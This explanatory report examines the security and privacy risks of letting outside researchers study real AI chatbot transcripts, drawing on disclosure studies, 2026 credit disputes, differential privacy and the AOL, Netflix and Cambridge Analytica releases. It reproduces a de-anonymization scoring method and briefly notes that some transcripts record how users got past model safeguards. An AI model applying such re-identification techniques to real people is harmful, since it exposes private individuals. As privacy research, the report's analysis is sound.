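# Security risks of giving outside researchers access to real AI deployment transcripts

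## What deployment transcripts contain and how outside access can expose them

A deployment transcript records a real person's conversation with an AI system, or the work an AI agent does on that person's behalf. The companies behind the large chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Microsoft (Copilot), hold enormous numbers of these transcripts. Outside researchers (academics, non-profit analysts and auditors whom the company does not employ) want to study them because they are the most direct evidence of how people use AI and how AI behaves outside staged tests. But people tell chatbots things they would tell few others, and every arrangement that lets outsiders learn from the transcripts also creates some way for that information to leak.

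Companies publish analyses of their own logs. For instance, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT on a plan for academics. All three authors work for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor. The company picks the questions in work like this, and an outsider with a different question, such as how often the model gave those scientists a wrong answer, cannot use the same data to answer it. Checking the published answers is hard too. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) relays a complaint from other researchers that OpenAI's team sorted the messages with an automated tool and did not read each one, which protected the scientists' privacy but left no way to verify the sorting by hand.

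### What a transcript holds

The simplest transcripts contain what the user typed and what the model replied. Many also contain files the user uploaded, such as contracts, scans, salary spreadsheets or draft papers. When the model works as an agent, carrying out a task by running commands and opening files or web pages, the log may include each of those tool calls and its result. A one-line request to sort out an inbox can produce a log containing the full text of forty emails, most of them written by other people. Transcripts also have metadata, such as the time and length of each message, the account and the rough location.

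Metadata can reveal what a conversation was about. Live Science's *Popular AI chatbots have an alarming encryption flaw* describes an attack in which researchers intercepted encrypted chatbot traffic and inferred the subject of the messages from features such as size and frequency. So if a company deletes the text of a conversation but leaves exact sizes and times in the file, someone with the file may still be able to infer the subject.

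*Chatbot Confessions*, a study by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues in the 2026 Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies, measured how often users disclose sensitive information in chatbot conversations. In August 2025, the team collected ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot conversations that users had put behind public share links and that search engines had indexed or web archives had saved. They discarded the model's replies, replaced obvious identifiers such as email addresses with coded placeholders, and used a language model on their own machine to find private details in context, such as a mention of an illness or an employer. Of the 100,342 conversations they analysed, 8,131 (8.1%) contained at least one disclosure. The rate works out at about 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot, though Copilot supplied only 2,571 conversations.

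The paper's percentages for each type of disclosure are shares of all disclosures, not of chats. Of the 9,623 disclosures, 3,485 were location details, nearly all of them addresses, and 2,217 were profile details such as names and jobs. Another 447 were financial details, 327 were health details, and 250 were passwords, keys and access tokens. Roughly one shared conversation in 300 contained a health disclosure. The paper rates three-quarters of all disclosures as low risk, typically a stray detail that would not identify anyone by itself. It rates 247 as critical, a label for things like credentials, health records with an identifiable subject, financial account details and data about children.

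Conversations of more than 15,000 characters had 2.5 times the risk rate of short ones, and 60% of the disclosures in long conversations came in the final quarter. Screening only the opening messages would therefore miss most of the disclosures in long conversations.

Mollaeefar and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, since people chose to share these chats and presumably kept more sensitive ones private. The true rates probably are higher, but the figures are imprecise. The automated detector was 77.5% accurate when checked against expert annotators, and the study left out religion, political opinion and sexual orientation because they were too hard to judge reliably. It also covered only users' own entries, so it gives no rate for agent logs. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users what they discuss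 with it, and 47% named health and wellness, 35% personal finances and 13% legal guidance. These are shares of people, not conversations, but they suggest that one health disclosure per 300 chats is low for private use.

### Four kinds of secret

Most people think first of personal facts about the user, and most privacy tools target these. Such facts harm the user only if someone connects them to that person, so removing the name and address helps.

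Facts about people other than the user are harder to handle. A user might ask how to talk to a sister about her diagnosis, or a manager might paste in an employee's performance review. The sister and the employee never used the system or saw its terms, they cannot opt out, and the user's consent to research does not cover them. Nobody seems to know how common such disclosures are. Mollaeefar and colleagues counted 1,492 disclosures of names, but that figure includes both users' own names and those of third parties.

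Logs also hold confidential work: business plans, source code, unpublished research, and the credentials that open a company's systems. A password or access key is more immediately dangerous than a medical detail because a reader can use it without working out whose it is. Some of the confidential work belongs to third parties. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, and where the assessment was peer review, the manuscript was someone else's unpublished work.

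The last kind is harmful information that isn't about any particular person, so removing names doesn't make it safer to share. Some users get around a model's safeguards and obtain, say, instructions for a weapon or working attack code. The transcript then contains both the method they used and the harmful answer. Safety researchers want these conversations because they show which safeguards fail, and a malicious reader would want them for the same reason.

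### Unpublished research and the disputes of autumn 2026

Two disputes in autumn 2026 brought concerns about confidential work into public debate. Liao and colleagues found that scientists developing a specific research question typically supply the idea themselves and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it. The log of such a conversation can contain an idea months or years before a journal publishes it.

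Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked for almost a year on equations that describe fluid motion, using Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the same area, by proving that an initially smooth fluid flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of the two sides' talks before the announcement. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on, or had access to, the Codex sessions where the pair had put all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

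OpenAI's public reply came with the announcement. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company stated that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely that the pair's usage had helped improve its models, but said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had done so. It also pointed out that the proofs differ and that, on a related problem without viscosity, the results differ too, because the pair had proved a version with an external force and OpenAI had proved one without. Whether Codex sessions could have reached the training data depends partly on the type of account. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Mills (2026) notes that OpenAI by default does not train on what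 enterprise customers enter, while users of personal accounts have to opt out.

By October, OpenAI had gone further, saying its investigation had confirmed that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result, according to *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), Research POP's summary of Tom Howarth's report in *Science*.

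The second dispute concerned biology. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group had studied such enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished material with Claude during that work. According to *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026), Anthropic replied that it had not known of earlier work describing the same finding and that Claude was not trained on user conversations. Mestre said he could not tell whether his group's material had contributed to the finding.

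The charge that either company used the scientists' chats is so far unproven, and neither researcher claims to have proof. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, offered a simpler explanation in 张's report. He argued that agents this capable can produce such results from the public literature alone, so scientists should expect AI to repeatedly reach results before they do.

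OpenAI's first answer is the one that matters for outside access, because it mentions de-identified data. De-identification removes the names from a draft proof but leaves the proof itself. An academic who reads transcripts for research may work in the same field as the people who wrote them, and so may be a rival.

Howarth's report raises the subtler possibility that someone who analyses many conversations together could learn which problems are attracting attention, or which look close to a breakthrough, without seeing any single result. In a field with a few dozen specialists, a handful of people asking about one unusual problem will stand out. The Navier–Stokes case suggests that very little information is enough to act on. By OpenAI's own account, it began its effort after hearing a rumour that two of the great open problems had been solved, and within days it had around 10,000 agents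 working together on one of them.

Some scientists already limit what they share with AI. 张 describes a geneticist in Münster, Sandra Laurentino, who now uses AI only to check code for errors and first replaces the variable names with generic labels. If many people do the same, transcripts will become safer to share but less useful for research.

### How the contents get out

Some of these conversations are already exposed without outside research. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that these contractors see no usernames but can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Anthropic and Google also use human reviewers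 for some chats. Tran and colleagues describe other chats exposed through carelessness. In December 2024 the chatbot provider WotNot left more than 340,000 private chat logs in unprotected cloud storage, and in August 2025 researchers found Google indexing ChatGPT share links that led to passport numbers and medical records. A research programme should therefore be judged by how much risk it adds to a level already well above zero.

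Outside access can add risk in six ways. One is re-identification, in which someone works out whose records they are reading even though the names have been removed, usually by matching the records with other information. Someone with a released dataset and some patience can do this without breaking into a system or breaking a promise.

In an onward transfer, an authorised recipient passes the data to someone unauthorised, perhaps a colleague or a business partner. The company that shared the records may not learn of it for years, if ever. An honest recipient can also lose the data to theft. A university laboratory seldom has the security staff of a large technology company, and an attacker will target whichever copy is easier to reach.

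A dishonest recipient passes the approval process and then misuses the transcripts, for example by looking up a former partner, selling the records or taking a user's idea. Accidental publication is probably more common. A researcher might leave a file in a public folder, or quote a striking sentence in a paper without noticing that the same sentence appears on the user's blog.

Finally, a court or a government can compel anyone who has the records to turn them over. Each additional organization that keeps a copy can also receive such an order, and a university may have neither the money nor the motive to fight it.

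A system's threat model describes which routes the system has to withstand and which attackers it is meant to stop, including what they know and can do. Contracts offer some protection against onward transfer but none against theft. Removing names reduces the risk from all six routes when the secret is a personal fact, but doesn't help when it is a research idea or a way around a safeguard.

### De-identification and its alternatives

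Users care more about the precautions taken when their chats are shared than about who receives them or why. Tran and colleagues gave each of their 300 respondents thirty short scenarios in which someone shared the respondent's ChatGPT history, and varied the recipient, the purpose, the content and the precautions. Informed consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal information each made the sharing more acceptable. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, and whether the purpose was research or advertising, had no detectable effect, so the study gives researchers no reason to expect that the public will make an exception for science.

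De-identification is the removal or masking of details that point to a person, such as names and email addresses. It makes identification less likely but still possible, partly because the tools miss things. Constantin notes that, according to OpenAI's page for the filter it runs before contractors see a chat, the filter can overlook uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is short. De-identification also does not necessarily remove a company's legal duties in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that a company's duty to inform people applies before any transfer of their data, whether or not the recipient could identify them.

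The deeper reason is that transcripts contain quasi-identifiers, details that identify no one alone but can do so in combination. Thousands of people are midwives and thousands are 58, but a town of 4,000 may have only one 58-year-old midwife. A long conversation contains dozens of such details, often mentioned in passing, and a tool that searches for names and phone numbers will leave them in.

A common protection for published statistics is a minimum group size, which is the fewest people or records a published group may contain. If the minimum is ten, an analyst who finds three conversations about a rare disease in one city withholds the figure. A known weakness of this rule is that subtracting one published count from another can expose a smaller group. Suppose one table shows that 50 users at a hospital asked about burnout, and a second table, which excludes surgeons, shows 49. Both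 groups are large enough to publish, but together the tables reveal that exactly one surgeon asked.

Differential privacy closes that kind of hole by putting a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what the analyst publishes. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a particular record and the other does not. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, with some randomness built in, and let S be any set of possible results. Then M is differentially private if, for every such pair (either way round) and every S,

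Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than e (about 2.72) times as likely with the record in the data as without it. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that the data include a certain person's conversation about bankruptcy can be at most 73% sure after seeing the published result. An attacker who starts at 1% can get to at most about 2.7%.

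The other number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. It must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise the definition would permit a procedure that prints one randomly chosen record in full.

An analyst usually meets the limit for a simple count by adding random noise with a typical size of about 1/ε. At ε = 1 the count is off by about one, which is negligible in a total of 4,000 but large in a total of three. At ε = 0.1 it is off by about ten. The noise therefore most distorts counts of rare events, which are often what safety researchers are looking for.

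The protection a stated epsilon gives depends on what counts as a record and how many releases draw on the same data. If the guarantee covers one conversation and a user has had ten, the factor for that user rises from e to e^10, about 22,000. The epsilons of successive releases also add up. Even a strict epsilon doesn't hide facts about groups. If 200 mathematicians are suddenly asking about one equation, that remains visible whether or not any one of them is in the data, so differential privacy offers little protection against the leak of a research direction that Howarth describes.

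### Forms of access

Data holders have five main ways of letting outsiders in. From most to least exposed, they are:

1. Public download. Anyone can copy the records, and no one can recall them. WildChat, a set of one million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share, is of this type. All the protection has to come from what the publisher removes beforehand.

2. Licensed download. Named researchers sign terms and receive a copy. The holder knows whom to blame if something goes wrong, and can sue or cut them off, but it has lost physical control. Theft, onward transfer and legal seizure all remain possible.

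3. Data enclave. Approved researchers analyse the records inside a controlled computing environment and cannot download them. Staff review the results before they leave, a step known as output checking, and many statistical agencies organise the whole arrangement around the Five Safes, a checklist covering people, projects, settings, data and outputs. A researcher who can read individual records can still remember one, or photograph the screen.

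4. Queries run by the data holder. The researcher sends a question or a program, the company runs it, and only the results come back. No outsider reads a conversation. On the other hand the company sees every question in advance and can refuse the awkward ones, and the researcher has to trust that it ran the analysis as asked.

5. Aggregate summaries. The company releases descriptions or counts that each cover many conversations, in place of the conversations; Anthropic Insights, a 2026 pilot that let outsiders study Claude's use without raw conversations, belongs towards this end of the list. Little can leak, and little can be verified, since a researcher who doubts a summary cannot open the chats behind it.

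Researchers use the term "structured access" for arrangements like the last three, which replace a copy with a controlled channel that limits who may do what.

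## AOL and Netflix: records released as anonymous

In 2006 two American companies published large files of customer records for research. AOL, an internet provider, released its members' web searches around the start of August, and Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released its customers' film ratings in October. Both had replaced names with numbers and treated the records as anonymous. Outsiders identified people in both files, using a different method for each, and chat transcripts are vulnerable to both methods.

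### Tracing an AOL user

Search companies rarely let academics see their logs, and AOL posted its file to attract academic researchers. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), filed with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), counts 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts, covering March to May 2006. All the searches from one account were labeled with the same ID number, so researchers and anyone else could follow a person's searches in order over the three months.

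Two *New York Times* reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, identified one AOL user from her searches. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision nearby, and for several people with the surname Arnold. With the help of phone listings, the reporters found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. They included "numb fingers" and "60 single men". According to UPI's *AOL snafu disrupts Georgia woman's life* (2006), the episode turned her life upside down. Some commentators had thought the alarm overblown because nobody had yet identified anyone. *Why the AOL Search Fiasco Matters* (Geist, 2006) points out that this argument lasted only days.

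Arnold could confirm the match. An outsider who names an account holder without asking may blame the wrong person, because several people may share an account, as the World Privacy Forum notes. Bloggers passed around the history of one user who had searched for "how to kill your wife" and then for pictures of dead people, but they could not tell whether that user was planning a crime or writing a thriller.

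Some of the queries were dangerous even if no one tried to work out who had typed them. A lawsuit described in Internet News' *AOL Sued Over Search Leak* alleged that they included credit card numbers, Social Security numbers and passwords.

AOL called the release a mistake. It fired both the researcher who had posted the file and that researcher's supervisor. Its chief technology officer, Maureen Govern, resigned on 21 August. A year later, AOL's research division still had no working website.

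### A public file cannot be recalled

AOL took the file down on 7 August, about a week after posting it, though Ramasastry (2006), in *Privacy and Search Engine Data*, puts the exposure at ten days. Other sites had already copied the file, and anyone can still download it. Sutherland (2006), in *EFF Goes After AOL*, reports that it was 440 megabytes, small enough to fit on a CD, and that individuals and businesses were using it by mid-August. Some people put the queries on searchable websites, where a curious neighbour could look through them without any technical skill.

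The courts took nearly seven years to produce a remedy. Members sued AOL in California in September 2006, and the company argued that its contract sent disputes to "the courts of Virginia". In January 2009, a federal appeals court read that phrase as meaning only Virginia's state courts (Goldman, 2009, *AOL Loses Venue Selection Dispute in Ninth Circuit*). Those courts do not allow class actions, so the judges refused to enforce the clause. Another judge let the California consumer claims go ahead in June 2010 (Venkat, 2010, *AOL's Disclosure of Search Data May Support Claims Under California Law*).

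A separate case in a federal court in Virginia produced the payout. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2012), class members could claim $50 if they believed in good faith that their searches were in the file, or $100 if a third party had identified them or could identify them. Anyone with larger losses could go to arbitration. AOL admitted no wrongdoing and capped the total at $5 million, or less than $8 for each account in the file. The court gave final approval on 24 May 2013, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court OKs $7.3 Million Class Settlement With AOL* (2013).

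The agreement could do little about the copies. If an identifiable member found their searches on another website, AOL would make "reasonable efforts" to help them ask that site to remove the searches. AOL did not have to sue the site or pay for anyone else's lawsuit.

### The Netflix Prize data

On 2 October 2006, less than two months after AOL withdrew its file, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Contestants received 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had given to 17,770 films between December 1999 and December 2005. Each entry had a subscriber number, a film, a score from one to five stars and a date. Netflix told contestants that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their records in the data, because it had published less than a tenth of its data and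 had altered some of it.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), two computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, tested this in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*. They first compared the file with the real rating histories of some acquaintances and found two of them in it. One had at most 1 altered rating out of 306, and the other at most 5 out of 229, too few changes to hide anyone.

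Their attacker knows a few films that the target has rated, with the approximate scores and dates, and wants the rest of the target's history. The attacker compares those facts with every record in the file and gives each record a score:

Score = Σ wᵢ · (e^(−|ρᵢ − ρ′ᵢ| / 1.5) + e^(−|dᵢ − d′ᵢ| / 30)), where wᵢ = 1 / log nᵢ

The sum covers the films the attacker knows about. For film i, ρᵢ is the number of stars the attacker thinks the target gave, and ρ′ᵢ is the number in the record. dᵢ and d′ᵢ are the corresponding dates, in days. (The printed formula omits the minus signs and absolute values, without which it would not reward close matches.) A film missing from the record adds nothing. A perfect match on the date adds the film's full weight, and a date 30 days off adds 37% of it. So if the attacker has a fact wrong, the right record scores lower but isn't ruled out.

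The weight wᵢ decreases as nᵢ, the number of subscribers who rated the film, increases. A film that 100 people rated counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 rated.

Some record always has the highest score, even when the target isn't in the file. The attacker therefore accepts the best record only if it beats the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Suppose the best record scores 1.4, the runner-up 0.8, and the standard deviation is 0.1. The gap is six standard deviations, so the attacker accepts the match. If the runner-up scored 1.3, the gap would be one standard deviation, and the attacker would conclude that there was no match. To check this rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the search for randomly chosen records, deleted those records and ran it again. With high probability, the search found the records when they were in the file and reported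 no match when they weren't.

### How much the attacker needs to know

They then measured how often an attacker with a given amount of knowledge could single out one subscriber. In each case below, the attacker's star ratings are exact, except for any films the attacker has wrong.

| Films the attacker knows | Accuracy of the dates | Subscribers singled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | within 3 days | 68% |
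| 8, of which 2 may be wrong | within 14 days | 99% |
| 8, of which 6 are right and outside the 500 most-rated | no dates | 84% |

When two films weren't enough to identify a subscriber, they still typically narrowed the candidates to about eight. The attacker didn't need a target with unusual tastes, since 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the top 500.

An attacker needs to know far fewer of a target's ratings to identify them if the films are rare. Suppose a file covers 480,000 people, and the attacker knows that the target rated ten blockbusters, each of which half of all subscribers have rated. If people chose films independently of each other, each blockbuster would halve the number of possible matches, and all ten would leave 480,000 / 2¹⁰, or about 470 people. If the attacker instead knew just two films, each rated by one subscriber in a thousand, the first would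 leave 480 people. The second would leave an average of about 0.5 people besides the target, so the target would more likely than not be the only match. In real data, the number of matches falls more slowly because choices aren't independent, as people who like one obscure film tend to find others like it.

Knowing roughly when a subscriber rated a film narrows down who they could be, even if the film is popular. If 240,000 subscribers rated a blockbuster and their ratings were spread evenly over six years, only about 3,200 of them rated it within two weeks of any given day.

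All these percentages apply only if the attacker already has the facts. To see whether real people disclose such facts, Narayanan and Shmatikov searched the Netflix file for about 50 users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a website where people post film ratings publicly. They found two very strong matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. One of the matched Netflix records included ratings of films about politics, religion and gay life, which revealed things that the person's public IMDb page did not. The researchers had no way to confirm either match and kept the sample small to respect IMDb's terms, so the trial can't show what share of IMDb users could be identified this way.

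### The cancelled second contest

Netflix announced a second contest in August 2009, this time with customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes in the data. Princeton CITP's *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder* warned that for many Americans those three facts alone would narrow the possible matches to at most a few hundred people. FTC staff raised concerns that autumn, and in December some customers sued over the first release.

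Netflix cancelled the contest on 12 March 2010 and settled the lawsuit. When the FTC closed its inquiry, it recorded Netflix's assurance that it would give any future dataset only to researchers who had signed a contract limiting its use (Mithal, 2010). The FTC did not decide whether the first release had broken the law. Cancelling the contest did not remove the copies of the first dataset that contestants already had.

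### How much harm the releases did

Few people are known to have suffered from either release. The *Times* traced several users among the more than 650,000 accounts in AOL's file but named only Arnold, with her permission. Narayanan and Shmatikov named neither of their two matches. The releases also had research value. Techdirt's *Netflix Cancels Plans For New Netflix Prize* (2010) questioned whether "anonymized" data can really be anonymous, but accepted that the first contest had apparently produced a lot of valuable research. AOL's file was less useful, partly because the scandal made some academics reluctant to use it.

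The number of known victims is a poor guide to the real number, because someone who looks up a colleague has good reason to keep quiet about it. Narayanan and Shmatikov worried less about mass identification than about a boss who hears an employee talk about films at work and uses those remarks to find the employee's whole viewing history. The sceptics are probably right that the average subscriber was in little danger, but the average risk doesn't apply to a subscriber whom someone is deliberately trying to find.

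Defenders of de-identification can also argue that AOL and Netflix did it badly. This argument is stronger for AOL, since a basic text search would have caught many of the card numbers. At Netflix, almost no subscriber had ratings close to another's, so there were no natural groups to hide people in. Narayanan and Shmatikov conjecture that adding enough noise to defeat their attack would also make the ratings useless for recommending films. A colleague suggested publishing the ratings without the film titles. Narayanan and Shmatikov thought this would make the attack harder but still possible, and they didn't know how much it would hinder the contestants.

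A file that is safe on the day of release may not stay safe, because attackers gain new methods and new outside data every year while the public file stays the same. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a retrospective on their earlier work, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) note that researchers have since identified people from credit card records, browsing histories, visited locations and writing style. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore want data holders to be required to show that nobody can link the records to individuals, and they favour methods with provable guarantees, such as differential privacy.

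They also warn that such a guarantee can provide almost no protection. Other researchers found that Apple's version used an epsilon of 16 per day, where specialists usually recommend about 1. Because the risk grows with e^ε, Apple's setting is more than three million times weaker than an epsilon of 1.

### Why chat transcripts are open to both methods

AOL's users had typed revealing facts into their searches, such as a town and a surname, so a reader could tell where to look for them from the text alone. Netflix's file had no such text. To identify someone who gave four stars to an obscure documentary, an attacker had to match the file against a second source, such as a public IMDb page or a remembered conversation.

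A filter that removes names, addresses and card numbers would have helped AOL a great deal, but it would not have helped Netflix, because no single rating identified anyone. Netflix also couldn't have listed the quasi-identifiers in advance, since any film might be the one an attacker knew about.

Chat transcripts contain both kinds of clue. A filter can catch a pasted address, but it leaves in quasi-identifiers. As with film ratings, an attacker can match these with another source, such as the user's blog. Barbaro and Zeller had to do this kind of matching by hand, but AI agents can now do much of it. The user's writing style may also identify them.

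The Netflix attack relied heavily on dates, so a company releasing transcripts can fairly easily make matching harder by removing exact times. Researchers would then be unable to study how one person's use of AI changes from day to day.

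## Facebook: the Cambridge Analytica transfer and the access that replaced it

Facebook let outsiders collect user data only if they accepted its terms, whereas AOL and Netflix had put their files online for anyone to copy. In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, broke those terms. He collected data on tens of millions of people and passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The transfer became a worldwide scandal in March 2018, while Facebook was giving researchers fewer ways to get data.

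### How the app collected data

Psychologists at Cambridge had found that the public pages a person "likes" on Facebook can predict their personality. Cambridge Analytica, part of the British group SCL, wanted such predictions for American voters. According to the FTC's complaint against the firm, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), Kogan was an attractive partner because he already had an app registered with Facebook, and older apps could collect data on their users' friends as well as on the users. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access, but it gave existing apps another year.

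That summer a survey company recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars to take a personality test and give the app access to their Facebook accounts. Half refused at first. The app then displayed a promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But it took each user's Facebook ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile, along with their birth date, city, likes and list of friends. It also took the friends' names, IDs, birth dates, cities and likes, unless their privacy settings prevented it.

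Kogan trained a model on test-takers' answers and likes, then used it to score their friends, who had not taken the test. His company, Global Science Research (GSR), matched the profiles to voter records and sent SCL the matched records with the scores. SCL had little use for a score unless it could find the voter, so anonymous data would not have helped it.

Estimates differ on how many people each stage reached. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated for three years, and some of the figures below come from its final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020).

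| Stage | People affected |
|---|---|
| Used the app | 250,000–270,000 in the US (FTC); about 300,000 worldwide (ICO) |
| Had data collected, mostly as friends of users | up to 87 million worldwide (Facebook's estimate) |
| Had data or scores passed to SCL | about 30 million US voters (ICO) |

On the worldwide figures, each person who used the app exposed nearly 300 others.

### What the consultancy did with the data

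GSR's first contract with SCL, in June 2014, covered 11 states. A second added the other 39, and in April 2015 GSR also agreed to hand over the Facebook data behind the model. SCL and Cambridge Analytica paid all the costs, more than $500,000. Kogan also shared data with the universities of Cambridge and Toronto and with a company owned by Christopher Wylie, who had worked for SCL.

Users had accepted terms that allowed much of this. In his statement to the US Senate, held by the National Security Archive, Kogan quotes a clause letting GSR "sell" and "licence" their data. But Facebook's rules barred commercial use, and the ICO judged in its July 2018 progress report that users, and especially their friends, had not given properly informed consent. Despite the ban, nothing in Facebook's system stopped a developer from passing the data on.

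The consultancy seems to have got less out of the data than it advertised. The ICO's final letter says that SCL mostly used standard, freely available software, its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, and its own staff doubted them. The firm added the Facebook data to a much larger store of voter files and commercial records. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of it, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine which data went into which campaign. It ruled out a role in Britain's EU referendum because the data Kogan passed on covered American voters.

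Facebook paid by far the largest penalties. In July 2019, the FTC announced that Facebook had agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. Facebook also paid the ICO £500,000. The ICO had SCL fined £18,000 for ignoring an order to give an American professor the data it held on him. Alexander Nix, who ran SCL and Cambridge Analytica, was banned for seven years from serving as a company director. He and Kogan also settled with the FTC.

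### A deletion that Facebook could not check

After press reports in December 2015, Facebook told Kogan and SCL to delete the data, and both certified that they had, though Nix did not sign SCL's certificate until April 2017. The ICO found that staff had searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 and were still deleting data from linked databases and backups around the time Nix signed.

Facebook could not search another company's servers or the private accounts of that company's employees. The ICO later found data in several Gmail accounts and evidence that people had shared it through file-sharing sites. Even with search warrants, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of material, the ICO could not always tell whether the data had come from Kogan's app. A search that finds no copies also does not prove that every copy has been deleted.

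Deleting the original records also leaves behind anything the recipient has built from them. According to the FTC's complaint, in 2019 people or companies still held the data, models based on it, or both.

### The myPersonality password

Another set of Facebook data from Cambridge leaked through carelessness. David Stillwell started myPersonality, a quiz app, in 2007, and Michal Kosinski joined him two years later. The app asked users to donate their Facebook data, made them confirm the choice, and collected no data from their friends. According to the *myPersonality Project website* (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015), six million people took a questionnaire before the app closed in 2012, and about 40% of them, or 2.4 million, donated data.

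Other counts are higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Data on 3.1 Million Facebook Users Exposed Through App* summarises a *New Scientist* investigation that found details such as age and relationship status for 4.3 million people, personality scores for 3.1 million and status updates for over 150,000. Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook's own figure was four million. The counts differ partly because the dataset held different details for different people.

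Stillwell and Kosinski removed the names and shared the data for non-commercial academic research. They vetted applicants themselves, and more than 280 people from nearly 150 institutions registered, according to SC Magazine's *Intimate data from 3 million Facebook myPersonality app users left exposed*. Some registrants worked at Facebook and Google, and Kogan also had access for a time.

One approved lecturer gave the login to students on a course, and it ended up on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. ITPro's *4 million Facebook users' details 'exposed by Cambridge academics'* reports that the login stayed there for around four years and could be found with a simple Google search. Stillwell and Kosinski closed the account when they learned this in April 2018. They call it the only such case in nine years, which is weak reassurance given how long this one went unnoticed.

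It is unclear whether any outsider used the password to copy the database. According to Newsweek's *Facebook Data*, *New Scientist* found that tracing who had used the data would be nearly impossible, and that identifying the people in it "would not be hard". Careful vetting and sincere consent had not protected the data, because anyone with the single shared password could open the database.

### Social Science One and the URL Shares dataset

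In 2018 two professors, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, set up Social Science One to give academics access to Facebook data without giving Facebook control of the research. Social Science One would choose the researchers, and Facebook would have no right to approve their findings. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily recall expecting to have data ready in about two months, but it took twenty.

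Arguments over privacy law caused most of the delay. Facebook sometimes argued that European law and its own settlement with the FTC prevented researchers from analysing data on individuals even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed. They thought it would be enough to group the data by web link, vet the researchers and audit every analysis. Facebook would accept only differential privacy, which King and Persily call "a technological solution to a political problem". Facebook (2020) said it had spent more than $11 million on the project and assigned more than 20 full-time staff to it.

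The URL Shares dataset came out in February 2020 with more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links, each shared publicly about 100 times or more. It shows how many people viewed, clicked, liked or shared each link, broken down by month, country, age group and gender. The counts for Americans are also broken down by political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the political pages people followed. Approved researchers worked with the data on Facebook's servers and could not download it.

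Facebook added random noise to every count, with a standard deviation of 2,228 for views. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (2022), a paper funded by Facebook's parent company, Meta, calculates that this gives ε = 0.349 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for a user more active than 99% of others.

Such a user had contributed 51,914 views, so removing that user from the data would lower 51,914 separate counts by one each. With this kind of noise, the combined effect of these changes is the square root of the sum of their squares, here √51,914, or about 228. That is a tenth of the noise, so the user's presence is hard to detect. Ignoring the small allowance δ, an attacker who was 50% sure that the user was in the data could become at most 59% sure. Protection was stronger for less active users and weaker for the most active 1%.

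The noise made unpopular links almost impossible to study. To find how many Americans viewed a link in a given month, a researcher has to add up 126 counts, one for each combination of seven age, three gender and six political categories. The noise in that total has a standard deviation of 2,228 × √126, or about 25,000. That hardly matters for a story with ten million views, but if 20,000 people saw a false rumour, the standard deviation would be larger than the true figure.

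*Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* warns that noise can also make the relationship between two measures look weaker or stronger than it is, or even reversed. The paper provides software to correct for this in simple analyses.

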